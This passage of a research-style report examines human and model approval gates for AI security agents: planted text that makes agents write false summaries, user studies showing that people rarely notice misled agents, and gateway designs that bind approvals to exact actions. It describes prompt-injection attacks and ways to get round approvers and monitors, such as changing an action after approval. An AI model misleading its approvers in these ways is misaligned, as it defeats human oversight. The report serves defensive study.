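Attackers make mistakes, and a model may repeat a false claim beside a detail that contradicts it. Clues like these increase the total variation distance. At the distance of 0.10 in the invented example, approvers who refuse 5% of honest requests can refuse at most 15% of the tampered ones, so at least 6.5 of the 7.6 attacks would still pass. Stopping half of the attacks without refusing more honest requests would require a distance of at least 0.45.

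*Poisoning the Watchtower* counted failed summaries but did not measure how easily a reader could tell them from honest ones. The two may often be hard to tell apart, because the same model writes both.

Fei and colleagues studied agents that replace the early part of a long conversation with a model-written summary. Leading models usually flagged planted instructions in these summaries but rarely flagged a false account number that the attacker had written as ordinary data. An instruction addressed to the model looks out of place in a document, while a false account number looks like a real one. The cover story in case A is also ordinary data, so a model may not flag it either.

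Summaries that flagged the planted text gave more protection. Fei and colleagues had software decide from each summary which payments and other actions to permit. The software named the attacker's account or address in its permissions for 7 of 230 flagged summaries, compared with 349 of 536 unflagged ones. Adding one warning sentence to otherwise unchanged summaries cut the rate from 61% to 39%. A human approver would probably benefit from such a warning too, but the model writing the summary has to detect the planted text first.

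Approvers can also ask questions. Schnell points out that the answers are new evidence, so the earlier limit no longer applies. In case B, asking for the source address that the login system recorded could settle the matter, as long as the answer comes from the record and not from the model's memory of it.

### Why a second check may repeat the first mistake

If two reviewers each miss 10% of attacks, requiring both to approve reduces the share missed to 1% only if their mistakes are independent.

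Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts that should fail separately fail for one shared reason. In a SOC, that reason can be one tampered summary. According to Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in an international engineering vocabulary, such failures make redundancy less effective. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, counts them among the significant reasons why safety systems in power plants are unavailable.

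Two people who read the same summary have only its text to go on, so the total variation limit applies to them jointly. Suppose each independently refuses 5% of requests at random, and both must approve before an alert is closed. Together they refuse 9.75% of both tampered and honest requests. Compared with one such approver, they reduce the number of attacks that pass from 7.2 to 6.9 but send back almost twice as many harmless alerts, 96 instead of 49.

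In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several employees had to sign each transfer from the wallet. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the attackers had altered the web interface that all the signers used, so each signer saw a routine transaction while authorising one that gave the attackers control. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers had not checked the full details on their separate hardware device. A tampered summary misrepresents the reason for an action rather than the action itself, but extra signatures still add little protection if every signer relies on the same false display.

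Reviewers can also influence each other. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital research, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Usually the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. A SOC that wants an independent second opinion should give the second reviewer different evidence and hide the first reviewer's verdict.

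A second model that reads the original logs sees more evidence than a person who reads only the summary. It can find signs of the attack that the first model left out, and it may resist the planted text. Suppose each model is misled on 38% of 20 attacks, and an alert closes only if both models call it harmless. If their mistakes were independent, both would be misled on 20 × 0.38 × 0.38 = 2.9 attacks. If the same texts misled both, the number would stay at 7.6.

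Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared the value of changing the model with that of changing the source. They had small models check proposed actions, such as restarting jobs and changing access rights, often against out-of-date information. An action went ahead only if two checks approved it. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that both checks approved.

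| | Both checks use the same source | The second check uses an independent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped far more than changing the model. But when every source was unreliable, two different models with separate sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. The independent source also didn't help in a separate test on financial documents, where the small models did the task poorly. The faults were stale data, not an attacker's lies, so we can infer little about a SOC from the exact rates.

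Other work supports the concern about shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided only about 2.2 independent votes' worth of information on language tasks. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that reports derived from one source can't together contain more information about the truth than the source does. A second reading can still extract something that the first reader missed.

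Whether a source is independent depends on who wrote its data. For case A, the security team's test schedule is an independent source, but a second copy of the web server's log in another platform is not, because it contains the same browser description.

### What the gate still provides

An approver who sees only the summary can still catch errors that a faithful summary shows, such as a recommendation that doesn't follow from the facts. The approver can also refuse an action that would do too much harm even if the stated reason were true.

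The gate creates accountability if the system records who approved what. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which considers human approval of agent-written drafts, argues that a gate cannot entirely prevent approval of a hostile draft but can make it harder to obtain, detectable and limited in its effects. It recommends tying each approval to the exact draft and logging the approver's identity. A SOC should also log the summary and the records behind it. Otherwise, an investigator may blame an analyst for missing something the screen never showed.

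Requiring approval also delays the action. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* argues that a delay on large withdrawals would have given the exchange time to review the transaction and freeze the funds. Similarly, waiting a few hours before closing an alert could allow time for another alert to arrive from the same machine. The delay helps only if someone uses it to get new evidence, and delaying containment also gives a real intruder more time.

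## How often do people notice that an agent has been misled?

People seldom notice, judging by the experiments so far. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attack had misled. When the only safeguard was a general warning at the start, people reported anything odd in about one task in twelve. No published experiment seems to have given working SOC analysts summaries altered by planted text, so the rate at a real approval gate is unknown. Studies of similar situations show how people check an agent's work and where their checks fail.

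Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need when the machine fails. Later research found that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually reliable. A SOC agent that gets most alerts right creates the same conditions.

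### Nine tasks with a misled agent

Li and colleagues recruited participants online and asked them to do realistic work, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to emails. Each person did three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack not mentioned in the instructions.

The attacks reached the agents in three ways:

- **Through what the agent read (five tasks).** For example, hidden text in a CV inflated a candidate's qualifications.
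- **Through what it remembered (three tasks).** In one, a false guide in a coding agent's knowledge base led it to recommend a malicious software package.
- **Through a tool it used (one task).** The description of a taxi-booking tool told the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

The CV task most resembles case A, because an outsider's false claim reaches the person deciding through the agent's account. In trial runs, the attacks succeeded almost 99% of the time on GPT-4o, which the agents ran on, so nearly all participants would have received a manipulated result.

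Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. They then asked for a description, and counted the attack as correctly identified only if the participant described how it worked. With just the opening warning, the rates were 8.6% for perception and 2.7% for identification.

Perception matters more at an approval gate, because an approver can refuse a request without knowing how the attacker interfered. But a suspicious participant, such as one who answered "unsure", might still have hired the candidate, and neither measure records whether people rejected the agent's result.

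The paper presents both rates as shares of participants, but they look like shares of tasks. Its results tables put 183 people in the group with the opening warning, and no whole number of people makes 8.6% of 183. They did 549 tasks between them, and 47 of those would be 8.6%. The paper also counts 85 of all 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. So more than a quarter of people probably noticed something at least once, while most of the attacks still went unnoticed. (The text gives different group sizes from the tables, but only those in the tables reproduce the paper's overall perception rate of 14.1%.)

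A more serious weakness is that every task contained an attack. Some people might have called an honest result questionable too, and an approver who is equally suspicious of everything gives no protection. Some of the attacks also gave few visible signs. The taxi agent showed an ordinary-looking fare, and a participant could have detected the deception only by finding the competitor's real price. The false source address in case B is equally hard to spot from the summary.

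### Technical experts

People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than other participants. With the opening warning, they noticed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. None of the experts noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1% of the other participants did.

Li and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge an agent's output but assume the agent worked properly. One participant trusted the AI with the logic and checked only for simple syntax errors. An analyst could likewise check that a summary uses the right technical terms and lists plausible addresses, without asking who wrote the field its main claim is based on.

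The evidence for this is weak. Chance could easily produce the overall gap, and with about 61 people per task in this group, the gap on the software package task probably amounts to about three people. The difference by education is harder to dismiss. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of a coding agent's hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Skill may have helped because the mistakes were in the code itself, where someone who knew programming could find them. Similarly, an experienced analyst may be good at spotting a misread log, but can't tell from experience with logs whether the company has hired someone to test its web server.

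In both studies, people's confidence was a poor predictor of whether they noticed an attack. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who felt confident about spotting AI problems noticed 8.0% of attacks, and less confident people noticed 8.9%. Those who reported low trust in the agent's work on a task noticed 23%, compared with 7% for the rest. But they rated their trust after the task, so noticing the attack may have lowered it.

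### Which warnings helped

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Attacks perceived |
| --- | --- |
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of people in the first group spotted the notice. The rate of correct identification also seems to have risen, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

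The alert helped most when checking was easy. Perception rose from 6% to 40% for cover letters, where a participant could reread the letter, and from 10% to 50% for web searches. It rose only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them an easy way to check.

A SOC would find such an alert hard to build because it would first need a way to recognise suspicious output. The commercial filters that Shah tested missed nearly all the text planted in logs. An approval gate also interrupts people, but it does so whether or not the request has been tampered with, so the interruption gives them no reason to suspect a particular request.

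People who saw the reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often said they trusted AI more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. An approval gate could reassure people in the same way, especially managers who know that a person approves every action but have never seen what the approver is shown.

### Checking the wrong thing

Dissanayake and colleagues studied what people do when they try to check a coding agent's work. They asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed the automatic tests, and in some it contained a silent defect, a mistake the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told all the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

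Participants completed 71 tasks with a silent defect. Most of them made an effort, but many of their checks could not have exposed the mistake:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Did any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

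Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 of 71, or 39%.

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then see that the balance wasn't zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which let the agent rather than the participant decide what to test.

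An analyst could make the same mistake in case A. They might confirm that the requests came from the stated address, that the times match and that the browser description mentions a security test. These checks would succeed because the summary matches the log. The analyst would discover the lie only by checking the company's schedule of tests.

People rarely suspected that they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed, and their average confidence was almost as high as when they succeeded. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes for those they missed. A SOC would learn little about how careful its approvals are by asking approvers how sure they feel.

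The earlier worked example assumed that approvers who open the raw record detect 90% of attacks. At that rate, approvers who opened every record would let 0.7 of the 7.2 attacks through. At 39%, they would let 4.4 through. The result depends heavily on how visible the problem is. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, and those rates would let through 1.8 and 6.6 attacks, respectively.

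Feedback may improve people's checks. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Analysts seldom get such feedback on the alerts they close.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people. If the effect is real, it is a problem for a SOC, where an approver may read hundreds of accurate summaries before a tampered one.

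### Analysts with the ticket open

Google has tested professional security analysts on model-written summaries, though without an attacker. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 of the company's analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. The researchers chose 50 closed incidents, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each incident from its ticket, where the original investigators had recorded what they found and did.

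Fifteen of the analysts read tickets and compared the model's summaries with those that colleagues had written at the time. The summaries were labelled only A and B. In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times (61%). They criticised the model's summary for factual errors in 42% of comparisons, and found such errors in the human summary in 4%. They criticised the model's summary for missing important details in 35%.

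Some of the model's errors could have changed a containment decision. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had already run. An approver who believed the summary might see no need to isolate the machine.

The summaries were much better when analysts edited the model's drafts than when the model wrote them alone. The analysts edited 75 drafts and reported correcting facts in 59% of them. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier work preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons.

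Experienced analysts can find many errors in a model's summary when they have the ticket in front of them and are asked to judge or correct the text. An approver has to accept or reject an action instead, usually with other alerts waiting. Kramer and colleagues also had no complete list of the errors, so they couldn't count how many the analysts missed. They warn that tired analysts may let some through.

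The ticket was also a better reference than an approver can expect, because it contained the conclusions of people who had already investigated. If an approver has only tainted logs to check against, a false summary can match them exactly.

### How analysts use models when they have a choice

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 security operations centre (SOC) analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of data and build context, and seldom to make high-stakes decisions. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data, reports in its *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) that the analysts worked for the security company eSentire and mostly gave ChatGPT routine, low-risk tasks, such as interpreting technical data and editing text.

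The Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues examined show a similar caution. Practitioners who had adopted language models favoured low-risk work they could control and easily verify. Of 58 opinions about the tools' reliability, 55 were negative. Yet in 18 posts, practitioners praised the tools for filtering out false alarms, and the attacker in case A wants to influence the decision about whether an alarm is false.

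People may not be this cautious at an approval gate. An analyst who asks a model to explain a command can see the command and has chosen the question, whereas at a gate the agent has already decided what to investigate, which records to mention and what to recommend. People's reports of their own caution are also unreliable. About three-quarters of Li and colleagues' participants said beforehand that they often or always double-checked AI output.

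### Following bad security advice

The closest experiment to a tampered summary is in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), which asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice. Eight people followed all of the bad advice, four followed some and three followed none.

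People were most easily misled when the advice came with a reason they already found plausible. The chatbot told some of them to run several antivirus programs at once because one would catch what another missed. This is bad practice, but it sounds sensible, and participants generally accepted it. They were more suspicious when the chatbot told them to leave the computer unencrypted or turn off the screen lock, because this conflicted with what they knew. Like the antivirus advice, the cover story in case A gives a reason that sounds plausible.

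Lit and colleagues probably made compliance more likely, because they told participants to ask the chatbot and didn't let them search the web. The tasks also called for everyday computer knowledge, whereas an analyst would bring much more expertise to an alert.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people, though. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), experts in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code) often followed a model's confident description of a vulnerability that did not exist. An analyst who receives an invented accusation, as in case B, could lose time in the same way or isolate a healthy machine.

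There is weaker evidence that model advice becomes less helpful as security tasks get harder. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave the same six tasks to 21 master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds. Ten could use any language model and eleven worked unaided. The students with models did better on easier tasks such as recognising phishing. On a hard task that involved matching defences to threats, they often recommended redundancy (spare systems) against previously unknown software flaws, although it offers little protection against them.

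Pekaric and colleagues warn that fluent answers can lead people to accept mistakes. But they didn't test the models alone, so they can't tell how many wrong answers came from the models and how many from the students. The groups were also small, and each had different people in it.

### The missing experiment

Each of these studies lacks something that an estimate for SOC approvals would need:

| Study | Participants | Problem in the AI's output | Could the researchers count misses? |
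| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people recruited online | Planted attacks | Yes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Planted defects, no attacker | Yes |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 security analysts | The model's ordinary errors | No |
| Lit and colleagues | 15 people doing basic security tasks | Deliberately bad advice | Yes |

The most important missing experiment would give working analysts a set of summaries, some altered by planted text, with the researchers knowing which ones. Without it, the percentages above can't serve as estimates for an approval gate, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. Analysts know their networks and expect attackers to lie, which should help them, but they also handle far more cases than these participants did, and a real attacker can keep improving a cover story.

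The ways people failed seem more likely to carry over to SOC work. Checking the wrong thing is no more useful there, and an analyst can feel as sure about a false summary as a programmer does about faulty code.

A good version of the experiment would mix a few tampered summaries into many untampered ones and let analysts use their normal tools at their normal pace. It should report both the unsafe approval rate (the share of unsafe requests that analysts approve) and the false refusal rate (the share of legitimate requests that they refuse). If it reported only the unsafe approval rate, an analyst who refused every request would get a perfect score.

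It should also report closures separately from containments. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* found that analysts tended to correct an AI towards doing less, and a single average would hide the effect of that habit.

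## Can the screen show exactly what will be done?

A screen can show exactly what will be done if the system generates it from the action itself (trusted rendering) and limits the approval to that action (binding). Engineers developed both ideas for digital signatures and online payments long before anyone needed them for AI agents.

### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a calculation on the bits of a file. The signer never sees those bits, only a page that software produces from them, so an intruder who controls the software can show the signer one contract and have them sign another. In the 1990s cryptographers named the property that would prevent this "what you see is what you sign".

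In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is strictly wrong, because a signer sees only one of many possible representations of the bits. It is fairly easy to ensure that the display and the signing device receive the same bits, but harder to ensure that those bits mean the same thing to the signer and to anyone who checks the signature later, on any computer and with any software. The document needn't look identical to both people, just as a blurred fax of an order is still valid if its meaning is complete and unambiguous.

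Payment law applies the idea to a simpler case. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets security rules for electronic payments, including one called dynamic linking. A bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the bank may accept a code only once. A criminal who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to a plumber therefore can't use it to send €5,000 somewhere else. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

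Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives two reasons why showing the exact action is harder for agents than for online banking. First, the description on a banking screen comes from the bank or a trusted device, but an agent normally writes its own, and the attacker may control the agent. Something outside the agent therefore has to observe the action and describe it. Second, a payment is easy to put into words, but a computer command may be encoded or depend on the contents of other files, and the outside software has to work out what the command will do without the agent's help.

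### From request to execution

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design that combines both parts. At its centre is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every consequential action has to pass through. The gateway holds the passwords and keys needed to act, and the agent doesn't. An approval goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the gateway to perform an action. It may attach an explanation.
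2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form that records the tool, every setting, every target, the requester and an expiry time. It leaves the explanation out.
3. It computes a digest of the standard form, which is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the action produces a different digest.
4. It draws the approval card from the standard form and serves it to the approver's phone by a route the agent can't reach.
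5. If the approver agrees, the phone signs a message that covers the digest, an identifier for this request and a random number used only once.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the action it stored in step 2.

Let *a* be the approved action, C the conversion to standard form and H the SHA-256 digest function. The approval covers the digest *d* = H(C(*a*)). Another action *b* can run under that approval only if H(C(*b*)) = *d*. Nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice *b* must be the same action as *a*.

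The standard form is necessary because software can write the same action in several ways, such as with its fields in a different order, and each version would otherwise look like a different action. Kodathala and colleagues found a small case of this problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strongest existing design they tested. The toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does, and three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch leads to a refusal, so it causes inconvenience but no wrong approvals.

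Carrying out the stored action matters as much as the digest. If the agent comes back after approval with different settings, the gateway refuses them. Kodathala and colleagues scripted four attacks that take place after a person has approved an action, such as changing the action or using one approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval named only the session, and none succeeded with the full design. They note that this is expected, since an approval that doesn't name an action can authorise any action.

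They also used Tamarin, a program that checks a security protocol against every possible sequence of messages. It proved that an action runs only if the approver approved that same action beforehand, given three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the card's trusted fields and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Nobody but the approver can register a phone as the approver's.
- The page that draws the card is honest.

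When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a successful attack. The last assumption is needed because the phone's signing component signs the digest without displaying it, so the approver relies on the page to match the digest. Lioy and colleagues described this gap between bits and their representation.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes an internet standard along the same lines, still in draft. The approver's software must generate its screen from the exact action, not from a separately supplied description. An organisation can also require the signed record to include a digest of the displayed text, so that an auditor can later check what text went with the approval. Schrock notes that this doesn't prove that the text physically appeared on the screen or that the approver understood it.

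### The card for the payroll server

In case B, planted text has led the agent to recommend isolating a healthy payroll server. Suppose the server runs Linux and the company uses Microsoft Defender. According to Microsoft, the command to isolate a machine contains the machine's identifier, the type of isolation and a comment. The identifier in Microsoft's example is a string of 40 letters and digits, which would mean nothing to an approver.

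A gateway could draw the following card from such a command. The values are invented.

| Line on the card | Value | Where the gateway gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Isolate a machine from the network | The command |
| Machine | PAYROLL-01, identifier 7c1f…e09a | Identifier from the command, name from the company's device inventory |
| Type | Full isolation | The command |
| Effect | Cuts all connections except those Defender needs | Fixed text that the SOC wrote in advance |
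| Approval | Valid once, until 14:35 | The gateway |
| Digest | 5b90…c2d7 | Computed from the standard form |
| Comment to be saved (AI-written, not verified) | "Source of repeated failed logins to remote access" | The command |

The gateway has to look up the machine's name in an inventory that the agent can't edit, or the most important line on the card would depend on what the agent reported. An identifier is also a better target than a network address, because networks reassign addresses. A command approved for an address might isolate a different machine if the address was reassigned before the command ran.

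Microsoft requires a comment with every isolation, so the comment is part of the action, and the gateway has to include it in the digest and display it exactly. This is awkward in case B, where the comment contains the false accusation. One solution is for the gateway to write the comment itself. In Microsoft's own example, the comment gives only the alert number, which leaves no room for a false reason.

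Schrock's draft instead allows the agent to add up to 280 characters on why it is asking for a person's approval, and the signature covers this text. The signature proves which reason went with the approval, but not that the reason was true. A SOC may still want the record, because an investigator could then show that the analyst approved based on a false statement.

This card makes the target clear to the approver. If the agent's summary described isolating a sales laptop but its command named PAYROLL-01, the card would show the mismatch. The approver can also see that the action affects payroll and consider the effects of an outage.

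### How much the trusted card helped

Kodathala and colleagues measured the benefit of the card with AgentDojo, a public collection of office tasks and planted instructions, which they combined into 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack. In each pair, the agent asked for approval to carry out the attack but described it as the user's task. Two versions of a program played the approver. One compared whatever was on the screen with the action that the task called for, and the other treated the agent's text as true whenever the screen showed any. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

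| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were all actions the gateway's rules allowed without anyone's approval, such as fetching a web page. The estimates are rough because the 609 pairs reuse only 26 planted instructions. The likely range is 42% to 65% for the agent's card and 0% to 11% for the trusted one.

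Requiring a one-time code, of the kind people type in to log on, left the success rate unchanged at 54%, because the code carries no information about the action.

The approver that compares the card with the task is more careful than any person, so 3% is a best case. With the other approver, an accurate card had no benefit because the agent's explanation was on the same screen and the approver preferred it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore keep the explanation collapsed under a label marking it as untrusted. Many SOC screens instead display the model's account most prominently.

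A card also has to be complete. Payment rules require it to show only the amount and the payee, which is nearly everything in a bank transfer. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card showing only those two facts on another simulated approver, one that reads the main fields and sometimes misses a difference. Even when the agent described its actions truthfully, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card. The short card left out an email's subject, text and any extra recipients.

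None of these tests involved people. The researchers chose how often each simulated approver would miss something, and they state that their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks.

### Language models as approvers

Some organisations already let a language model approve an agent's actions, so the researchers could test this kind of approver directly. The 15 models in the test described earlier came from nine vendors. They judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked slightly suspicious, such as an unusually large payment that the user had requested.

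Every model caught more attacks with the trusted card, and the overall rate rose from 30% to 98%. The weakest model went from 13% to 90%, and the model that did best with the agent's description went from 52% to 100%. The models did worst, catching 88% of attacks, when the card displayed a wrong but plausible value.

The models refused 16% of harmless actions when they saw the trusted card, and none when they saw the agent's description. The test itself caused most of these false refusals. The researchers had replaced the contents of messages and files with strings such as "<report placeholder>", which the card displayed, and the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of a report. They gave this reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the better detection of attacks, which would still be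 92% if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

A real system could have a similar problem. A card shows details that a description would leave out, and an approver who doesn't recognise one of them may refuse a legitimate request. On a SOC's card, the unfamiliar detail could be a bare machine identifier or a shortened command.

Removing the agent's explanation from the trusted card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. The explanation therefore did little harm, and the models behaved much more like the approver that compares than the one that believes. It is unknown whether people would do the same.

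Models acting as approvers have done worse in other studies. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents' justifications made monitoring models more willing to approve actions that broke the rules. Weng cites a test in which the automatic permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed a substantial share of risky actions. It missed more when it was unclear how much the user had authorised.

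In the 15-model test, every approver could read the user's request, so the hidden recipient in the email to the boss stood out as something the user hadn't asked for. A SOC agent proposes isolating the payroll server after reading the logs, without anyone having asked for it. An approving model would therefore have an accurate card but no independent statement of what ought to happen. The 98% is a good estimate of how well current models compare an action with a known request. It would apply to a SOC when an analyst has ordered the isolation of a particular laptop and the agent's command names another machine, but it doesn't apply to case B.

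A model approver could read the logs to make up for the missing request, but then the planted text could mislead it too.

### A second device made no measurable difference

Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether the approver's phone adds protection and measured no benefit. They compared the full design with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons from the scripted scenarios and in every AgentDojo test. The three exceptions came from an option to approve similar actions in advance, which only the full design offered.

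The test's result was almost certain in advance, because the phone is meant for cases where the attacker controls the computer's display, and in the test the attacker never did. The phone also produces a signature that an outsider can verify, which a click on the agent's computer doesn't. For a SOC, the phone is probably worth the trouble if analysts approve actions on the same machine that runs the agent, or if the organisation may have to prove later who approved what.

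A separate device still helps only if people read what it shows. The signers in the Bybit theft had one and didn't check the full details on it.

### What agent software does by default

Most developers get their approval gate from a runtime, a software library that runs the agent and can pause it until someone approves. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine, reviewed the code of the tenth, and counted two runtimes twice because each offers two ways to ask a person for approval. One had no approval mechanism.

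| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The approval is tied to the exact action | 3 of 8 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Each approval works only once | 2 of 7 passed, and 5 ran the action again after someone restored an earlier saved state |
| An outsider can verify the approval record | None |

The OpenAI Agents SDK was one of the three that tied the approval to the action. It rejects a resumed run if the settings have changed. LangGraph and Agno failed because they run whatever action is in the saved state when work resumes, so someone who can edit that state can replace the action after a person has approved it. Google's toolkit resisted changes to confirmations but not to its stored sessions.

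None of the seven runtimes the researchers could test limited how many approval requests an agent may make in one run. The runtimes that provide an action's settings as separate fields also leave the developer to build the approval screen. Kodathala and colleagues found that most successful attacks on existing designs exploited the display, so the code that draws the screen needs as much testing as the code that checks a signature.

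The audit didn't include the SOC products from Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and it tested only each runtime's default behaviour. A careful team can close several of the gaps. But an organisation that builds its own SOC agent might well start from one of these libraries and assume the approval step is secure because it exists.

Tying approvals more closely to actions adds little delay. The gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to handle a request that needed approval and another 3.4 to verify the answer, excluding network time and the time the person took to respond. Microsoft's toolkit and Google's protocol for payments by agents already do this well.

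### Commands that no card can explain

An isolation command has three fields, and a gateway can describe all of them. Some agents can also run arbitrary commands on a machine, for example to collect files or remove a program. For those commands, an accurate card has to explain what a line of code will do.

Weng built a prototype that tries to show exactly what a command will do. It reads the command, undoes common forms of encoding, opens any script the command refers to, and lists the effects that matter for security, such as running code from the internet. If it can't work out what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable and asks a person. A command that uses a program on the prototype's trusted list can run without a prompt if the prototype finds no danger in it.

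Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that other people had written. Weng generated 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and took 28,798 examples of everyday use from tldr-pages.

| Response | Abuses | Ordinary commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

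Adding programs to the trusted list would spare approvers many pointless prompts but let more abuses through. Most of the ordinary commands that the prototype marked as uninspectable got that label only because their program wasn't on the list, and every abuse that passed silently used a listed program. Weng argues that a tool that only reads commands before they run can't avoid this trade-off, wherever its designers set the balance.

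The table also contains worse news for approvers. The prototype asked about 90.0% of the abuses and 95.9% of the ordinary commands, so the fact that it asked gives an approver no reason for suspicion. A specific danger is more informative, since it was over three times as common among the abuses. (The comparison is rough, because the two collections cover different programs.)

The 10.0% depends on what counts as an abuse. Of the 133 commands that passed, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which the prototype allows, and 8 did harmless things such as creating a folder. Weng describes 21 as genuine gaps in the analysis. An earlier version let 15.0% through, and adding a few rules reduced this, so further work could presumably lower it again. Weng didn't build the parts that would force every command through the analyser or protect the approval screen and, like Kodathala and colleagues, ran no tests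 with people.

A SOC can avoid much of this problem by giving its agent a short list of actions with fixed fields, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or blocking an address. The approver then gets a card that is both complete and readable. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built works this way. Each tool declares its fields in advance, and the gateway refuses any field it doesn't recognise. The approach makes the agent less flexible, and someone who can read code has to review anything outside the list.

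### An accurate card beside a false reason

Every line of the card for the payroll server is accurate except the comment, yet nothing is wrong with the server. If an intruder really did control PAYROLL-01, the gateway would draw the same card, apart from the time and the digest. An approver who has only the card must therefore refuse justified and unjustified isolations at the same rate, as with identical summaries. An analyst might refuse because salaries go out tomorrow, but that reason would apply equally if the intruder were real. The source address that the login system recorded would show whether there was an intruder, but an isolation command doesn't include it.

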